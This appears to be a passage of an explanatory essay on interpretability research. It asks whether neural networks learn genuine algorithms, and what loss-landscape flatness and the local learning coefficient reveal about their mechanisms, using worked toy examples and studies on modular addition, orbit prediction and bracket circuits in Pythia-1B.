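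The contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 130 to 160, and a third boosts those ending in 8. Together they single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition similarly, with each frequency narrowing the possible answers until one remains. The neurons are also reusable. There are 501,501 ways to add two non-negative whole numbers and get at most 1,000, so 3,200 neurons could not cover them if each handled only one sum.

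The two cases differ in how systematic their parts are. In the modular-addition network, one formula describes how every frequency contributes, and it applies to all pairs. A collection of rules for particular ranges and endings may have gaps, and a rule learned for one range may not extend to the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for a helix in GPT-J doesn't show which case applies there, because neurons could apply narrow rules to numbers represented on a helix.

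### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 means that predictions account for all the variation).

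Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need little data for this, but this network's predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One contained a single mass and no distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

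The five formulas are weaker evidence than the inaccurate force predictions. The search always returns some formula, so inaccurate predictions could produce a different one each time even if the network had a single internal method. The inaccurate predictions themselves show that the network could not easily use what it had learned about orbits to work out forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. The published network had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, using simpler orbits with one planet, and added noise to the inputs to make long predictions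 more stable. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the networks' internal activity.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two past positions of the planet represented the forces that Newton's law uses. The network given 100 represented the ellipse that the planet follows, as in Kepler's earlier description of orbits. This second network represented the forces less clearly but predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

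Fitting an ellipse and continuing along it is a method with steps, so if the long-history network works this way, it has learned an algorithm, though not Newton's. The evidence that it works this way is indirect, because a quantity that we can read from a network may play no part in its answer, as Vafa and colleagues point out about such readings in general.

### When a rule is hard to avoid

The best evidence that a network has learned a rule comes from tasks where similar inputs have different answers and the network still answers new inputs correctly. Nanda and colleagues' network learned modular addition and correctly answered almost all the pairs it had not seen. It could not have done this by storing the training pairs or by smoothing between neighbouring numbers, so something in its weights must capture how the answer depends on both inputs.

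The network could still rely partly on smoothing. Once it has turned each pair into the angle of its sum, pairs with the same answer lie close together, so it could answer a new pair by comparing it with its nearest neighbours. The structured part would then be the computation that produces these angle features. Image networks are harder to judge because similar photographs often share a label before any processing, so good accuracy is weaker evidence that a network has built such features.

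*Deep learning as program synthesis* replies that structure may exist in a form researchers cannot yet read, and this reply applies to the untidy cases too. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza gives it some support, because networks that looked different unit by unit turned out to have much in common when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied whole groups of units. Studying groups of units might also make the tangled skull or the bag of heuristics clearer.

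But this reply could explain away any result. The essay observes that researchers tend to find mechanisms where they look carefully, but that observation comes mostly from cases where they found one. A proposed algorithm is better supported when it predicts something that could have turned out false, such as which parts the network needs. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm passed this kind of test when they removed ten directions and the network did worse than guessing. Nobody has described an algorithm for the tangled skull that could be tested this way.

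### Testing outside the training data

Mechanisms that give the same outputs on familiar inputs may give different ones on unfamiliar inputs, so harder tests can reveal differences that ordinary test accuracy misses. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, an early large language model. It correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A single procedure for adding would not depend on the objects. Kumar and colleagues caution that larger models can stop making such errors without their internals becoming more unified.

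Passing a test on unfamiliar inputs is good evidence against simple smoothing. Suppose we train on sums of two numbers from 0 to 9 and then ask for $12+15$. A nearest-neighbour method returns the answer to the closest example, $9+9=18$, while counting gives 27. However, a straight-line fit with a weight of 1 on each number also gives 27, because ordinary addition is linear, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network counts.

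Poor generalisation also does not settle whether a network learned an algorithm. Fitting one of Kepler's ellipses to an orbit is an algorithm, but it would fail for a planet pulled strongly by two stars. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the underlying law to handle situations far outside its training data, but their experiments on ordinary orbits do not test this. A network can also contain the right procedure and fail because it has no useful representation of an unfamiliar input. The modular-addition network, for example, has no symbol for 113, so we cannot give it a sum that includes that number.

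Vafa and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing how a network adapts to new tasks that depend on the same underlying facts. They also applied this test to networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A good model of the game should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of one with no such training. When they trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had kept the information its original task required but lost much of the rest.

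Across several types of network, those that scored better on these tests also did better on new tasks about the board, such as working out which player had more pieces. The tests can therefore show what a network's knowledge is useful for, but they cannot distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, which give the same answer to every pair of numbers, or the orderly skull network from the tangled one. That requires evidence from the weights or internal activity.

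## What the shape of the loss landscape can show about a network's mechanism

Two networks can give the same outputs but sit in differently shaped parts of the loss landscape, so the shape might show how they compute those outputs. This would be useful because researchers could measure the shape automatically throughout training, without first working out what each part of the network does. Two simple models show that the shape cannot reveal structured computation in general, although it can give clues.

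### The same shape for true and shuffled labels

Take a model that computes a fixed list of features from each input and trains only the weights $w$ that combine them. Let $\Phi$ hold the features, with one row for each of the $n$ training examples, and let $y$ hold the labels. With half the squared error as the loss,

$$L(w)=\frac1{2n}\lVert\Phi w-y\rVert^2,\qquad H=\frac{\Phi^{\top}\Phi}{n}.$$

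The labels do not appear in the Hessian, so if the model can fit any labelling, its solution is exactly as flat for shuffled labels as for true ones.

Suppose the features are $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the correct output always equals the input.

| Labels | Learned function | Hessian eigenvalues | Prediction at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: −1, 0, 1 | $x$ | 1.52, 0.67, 0.15 | 2 |
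| Shuffled: 1, −1, 0 | $1.5x^2-0.5x-1$ | 1.52, 0.67, 0.15 | 4 |

Shuffling the labels moves the bowl-shaped loss to a different place in weight space without changing its shape. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks, therefore stays at 3/2.

Models of this kind can generalise well. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-label experiment, got a test error of 1.2% on MNIST by solving a single linear system. The same method can fit any labels, but if the labels were shuffled, the test error would be close to 90%.

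This means that a flat minimum is not enough to show that a network has learned the pattern in its data. The shape of the loss landscape may still be informative in some networks. When a network learns its own features, the labels influence those features and so can affect the Hessian. With cross-entropy loss, the labels can also affect the Hessian through the confidence of the predictions.

### A flat network that computes nothing

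Now take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias, on a task where the correct answer is always 0. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and every hidden unit computes $\mathrm{relu}(x-2)$. No unit is ever active, so the network correctly outputs 0 for every input, including new ones.

If we change the 1 that multiplies $x$ and the −2 by less than 0.5 each, the units stay inactive. The outgoing weights can take any value. The loss is therefore exactly zero throughout the neighbourhood, and so are the Hessian and $\lambda$. (An output bias would add one curved direction, because changing it would change every output.)

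This network shows that flatness and good generalisation, even together, do not imply structured computation. The task is trivial, and the low $\lambda$ correctly indicates a simple solution, but a solution can be simple because there is nothing to compute. The *Flatland* networks that became flat before learning useful features were in a similar state, except that they had not fitted their data.

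### Discarding information

*Information Loss → Basin flatness*, a 2022 essay, gives a better argument for a link between geometry and mechanism, starting from how the training examples constrain the weights. Keeping the output fixed on one example normally removes one free direction, so a network with $N$ weights that fits $k$ examples usually has at least $N-k$ flat directions, and more if some of the constraints overlap.

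Two or more training examples can place overlapping constraints on the weights. The overlap shows up in the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, computed for each example. If one example's gradient is a linear combination of the others' gradients, that example adds no new constraint. When the network fits the training data perfectly and the loss is squared error, the number of linearly independent gradients equals the number of independent directions in weight space along which the loss curves.

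According to the essay, this overlap usually arises because the network discards information. If two inputs produce the same activity in some layer, changing any weight after that layer affects the output in the same way for both. ReLUs strengthen the effect because an inactive unit also blocks the gradient to the weights before it.

For example, suppose a network with two hidden units must give the answers 0, 0 and 1 for inputs 1, 2 and 3. It has six weights, counting the hidden biases. Here are two solutions:

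| Function | Hidden activity for inputs 1, 2, 3 | Independent gradients | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{relu}(2x-5)$, second unit inactive | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| $-\tfrac12\mathrm{relu}(2x-3)+\tfrac12\mathrm{relu}(4x-7)$ | (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 5) | 2 | 4 |

The first solution treats inputs 1 and 2 alike from the hidden layer onwards, while the second distinguishes them in the hidden layer and then cancels the difference at the output. In this case, the extra flat direction reflects a difference in how the two networks work.

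However, flat directions can also arise without loss of information. If we train $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ on the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, the gradient of the output for the second input is twice that for the first, so one direction is flat. This flatness comes from redundant training data. With both weights equal to 1, the outputs are 2 and 4, so the model still distinguishes the inputs. When a reader of the essay questioned whether flatness implies information loss, the author replied that it strongly suggests information loss but does not prove it.

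The author was also unsure how information loss relates to the complexity of a network's circuits. In early experiments on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, neither circuit complexity nor the number of flat directions was a good predictor of which solution training found.

### Counting independent features

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, describe the same geometry in terms of features. Their example is

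$$f(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x,$$

which has the features $1$, $x$ and $\cos x$. Each entry of the Hessian is the average product of two features over the training inputs, up to a constant. Larger features produce more curvature, while features that duplicate each other on the training inputs leave a flat direction. The breadth of the basin therefore depends on how many independent features there are and how large they are.

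A direction in which the training loss is flat can still change predictions on new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are $-2\pi$, 0 and $2\pi$. The features $1$ and $\cos x$ both equal 1 at all three, so they act as a single feature on the training data. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 26.3, 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising $\theta_0$ and lowering $\theta_2$ by the same amount, which leaves the training outputs unchanged. At $x=\pi$, however, $\cos x$ is −1, so the same change alters the prediction.

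This Hessian is the matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi/n$ from the first counterexample. It depends only on the features, so when they are fixed, the count is the same for true and shuffled labels and cannot show whether the model combines its features correctly.

A reader also objected that the example is unusually simple because the output is linear in the weights. In a deep network, the "features" in the Hessian are derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. These need not match the parts researchers look for, such as a wheel detector. Rescaling layers also changes the sizes of these derivatives, though not the number of independent ones. Dinh and colleagues raised this rescaling problem.

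### Finding modules through flat directions

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes using flat directions to find a network's modules, which are parts with many connections inside them and few to the rest of the network. It replaces the training loss with the squared difference between the network's outputs before and after its parameters are changed. Otherwise a direction could look flat because the network had swapped one set of errors for another.

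They identify three internal causes of flat directions. The first is dependence among the activities in a layer. If one unit's activity is always a fixed combination of the others', there is one flat direction for each unit in the next layer, so 100 if that layer has 100 units. The second is a similar dependence among the gradients that pass back through a layer. The third is ReLUs that are active on exactly the same examples. Two such units have four flat directions between them instead of two, because we can mix their signals and undo the mixing in the next layer.

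Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, all else equal, modular networks are more degenerate, and that learning should therefore favour them. Their argument depends on how flat directions interact. With the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, we can move either weight away from zero without raising the loss, but not both at once. The effective number of weights, $2\lambda$, is therefore 1, rather than the 0 it would be if both could move freely together. If two modules do not interact, changes inside one do not affect which changes inside the other leave the loss the same, so we can move along flat directions in both at once.

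This leads to a rough rule for finding modules, which is to divide the network so that the interactions between the parts are as weak as possible on a logarithmic scale. If we ignore differences in loss below $10^{-6}$, a connection between modules has no effect when its weight is below about 0.001, the square root of that limit. Two connections with weights of 0.01 restrict the modules about as much as one with a weight of 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues offer this rule as a starting point, since real connections are rarely independent.

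One objection to the argument is that if a module has many flat directions because only its outputs matter, so does a whole network, which we can regard as one large module. Dividing it in two seems to add constraints, because two sets of outputs must now stay fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument about interactions partly answers this objection, but it holds the connections between modules fixed. They acknowledge that changing those connections could create more flat directions, so they cannot confidently conclude that more modular networks have a lower $\lambda$ overall.

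These extra directions can remove the advantage completely. Take a two-layer linear network that copies two independent inputs with variance 1 to two outputs. One solution passes each input through its own hidden unit. Another stores $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ in the hidden units and then recovers the inputs from them. Only the first is modular, but with half the squared error as the loss, both have a Hessian with four eigenvalues of 2 and four of 0, and both have $\lambda=2$. ReLUs would restrict this kind of mixing, so modularity could still be an advantage in networks that use them.

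Even if modular networks tend to have broad basins, finding a network in a broad basin doesn't show that it is modular. Suppose 10% of solutions are modular, and 90% of the modular solutions and 60% of the others lie in broad basins. Then only about 14% of the solutions in broad basins are modular. A network with every unit inactive, for example, lies in the broadest possible basin but has no working modules.

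### Two mechanisms on one path

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against the common view that each algorithm has its own basin and that grokking is a move from one basin to another. Its example is Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, in which memorised answers coexisted with the growing algorithm for thousands of epochs.

A small model shows why the landscape can miss this. Suppose that a network contains a lookup table with strength $a$ and an algorithm with strength $b$, and that both give the correct answer, 1, on every training example. If we train only the strengths,

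$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2.$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at every solution. At $(1,0)$ the network uses only the table, at $(0,1)$ it uses only the algorithm, and in between it uses both. If the table outputs 0 for new inputs, the network outputs $b$ for them, so the solutions generalise very differently even though the training loss has the same shape around each one.

In a comment on the essay, a defender of the basin picture proposed a stricter definition, in which two points belong to the same basin only if the networks at those points use the same internal steps. Under this definition, the network passes through dozens of basins during training. The link between basins and algorithms becomes true by definition, but we would have to identify the algorithm before we could find the basin's boundaries.

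In experiments discussed in other comments, researchers looked for low-loss paths between trained networks and found that curved paths, but not straight ones, could join networks with different mechanisms. A straight low-loss path may therefore be better evidence of a shared mechanism than being in the same connected region. It is not conclusive, because a straight path joins the table to the algorithm in the small model above.

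Large changes inside a network can also leave the height of the loss almost unchanged. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), 20 networks learned to add modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

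Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained a separate output layer on the hidden features, using only the training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features were useful well before the network's own output layer fully used them. Their training method takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is small, so the weights keep moving on a plateau. They tracked the height of the loss but did not track its curvature, which may have changed.

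### Comparing λ with known circuits

Researchers have also tested whether changes in $\lambda$ coincide with the formation of circuits identified by other means. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used degeneracy to divide a network's training into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages for a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases. It then developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The geometry also indicated a fifth stage, but the main change in that stage remained unidentified.

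According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers detect a change in $\lambda$ after training and match it to a known event. They have not yet shown that they can predict such an event.

We can get more detail by measuring $\lambda$ for one part of a network at a time. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model. Heads with similar $\lambda$ curves over training had similar functions, which the researchers had classified separately, based on the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, ended training with lower $\lambda$ than heads that had memorised many phrases.

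In one case, the measurements led to a new prediction. Two induction heads had almost the same $\lambda$ on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and tested this by removing each head in turn. As they had expected, removing the head with the higher value on code did the most damage on text with punctuation and special characters.

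A related method measures how a part's response to small weight changes depends on the training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) used it to find a pattern that separated the heads in a known induction circuit from the rest. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then used this pattern to decide which training tokens to emphasise. Ignoring the tokens most closely linked to the circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming, while counting them four times as much made it form sooner.

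Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two algorithms a network learned. They trained it to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, but excluded from the training data sequences such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each type of bracket. The excluded sequences distinguish the two algorithms, because only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

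They looked for training sequences that would raise $\lambda$ for one algorithm more than for the other, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Extra training sequences | Effect on $\lambda$ | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

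With the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. The "almost equal" sequences shifted the balance towards nesting, also as intended. Wang and Murfet had designed them to do this by raising $\lambda$ for counting, but $\lambda$ fell for both algorithms.

This is good evidence that the measurements can help choose training data, but weaker evidence that $\lambda$ caused the change, because the extra sequences may have taught counting or nesting more directly. The networks' answers to the excluded sequences, not $\lambda$, showed which algorithm they had learned.

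### A test in a larger language model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) make the most demanding comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, predicts closing brackets. Without using geometry, they identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and other blocks. Removing the signals that track which brackets are open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

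Ji and colleagues then compared this circuit with the geometry at 154 points in training. At the end of training, removing components with a higher estimated $\lambda$ tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

They also tracked how tightly the predictions constrained each component's weights, using the trace of the Fisher information matrix. Changes in this trace correlated with changes in the effect of removing the component (median 0.51). But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Comparing each component's trace with the typical removal effect across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. The correlation was also only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49), so it would have been a poor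 way to find the circuit.

Adding up geometric measurements of single components can also miss what they do as a group. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the effects of removing each one alone would imply. The sum of their traces correlated with the sum of the individual effects (0.71), but hardly at all with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

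The standard sampler for estimating $\lambda$ was also a problem because it moved the weights by several times their typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region around the trained network. Ji and colleagues kept their measurements within a region where the predictions barely changed.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The value of $\lambda$ can put an upper bound on some kinds of complexity. Suppose a network stores 1,000 answers in weights that the loss constrains independently. The loss then curves in at least 1,000 directions, so $\lambda$ is at least 500. An accurate value of 50 would rule out such a table, but the network could still be running an algorithm, smoothing between examples or computing nothing. Estimates for large models may not be accurate enough for this argument, though they can still show that something has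 changed.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Level training loss | The average fit to the training data is steady | Whether the features or predictions on new inputs are changing |
| Low sharpness or low $\lambda$ | The loss constrains the weights loosely | Which mechanism the network uses, if any |
| Sudden change in $\lambda$ | Something may have changed inside the network | What changed |
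| $\lambda$ for one part on chosen data | This part may be specialised for these data | What the part computes |
| Removing a part (ablation) | The network relies on that part | How the part works, and whether other parts can replace it |
| Replacing an internal signal with a predicted one | The network uses the signal as proposed | Whether it does so on other inputs |
| Correct predictions on new inputs | The proposed mechanism, over rivals that predict something else | Rivals that make the same predictions |

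Identifying a mechanism usually takes more than one of these tests. For example, the bracket networks' answers to sequences such as "())(" show whether a network checks nesting, but not which parts do the checking. In Pythia-1B, removing the signals for open brackets showed that the model depends on them, but it was 61.4% accurate, so even a correct account of the circuit would have to explain many wrong answers.
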